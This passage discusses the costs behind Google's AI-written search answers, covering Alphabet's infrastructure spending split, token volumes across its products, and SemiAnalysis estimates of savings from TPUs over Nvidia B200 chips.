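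Alphabet's capital spending figures don't show the cost of AI-written answers either. At the end of 2025, about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networks. Alphabet did not break down the server spending between TPUs and GPUs, or between training and inference. It lists search, advertising, cloud customers and Google DeepMind's new models among the reasons for the spending, but does not say how much goes to each.

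Token totals also combine different products. In the third quarter of 2025, customers who connect their own software to Google's models used 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, which was under a quarter of the monthly total of 1.3 quadrillion. The rest came from search, the Gemini app and Google's other products, in unknown proportions. A token in a short summary also counts the same as a token of video analysis, although people may value them very differently.

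By SemiAnalysis's figures, the same work would cost about 44% more on Nvidia's B200 than on Google's Ironwood TPUs. If a quarter of searches get a full answer, TPUs would save Google about $2.3 billion a year, estimated from the cost per answer. That is a little under 1% of its search revenue. The saving would be about $0.1 billion with short summaries and about $9 billion with long research answers.
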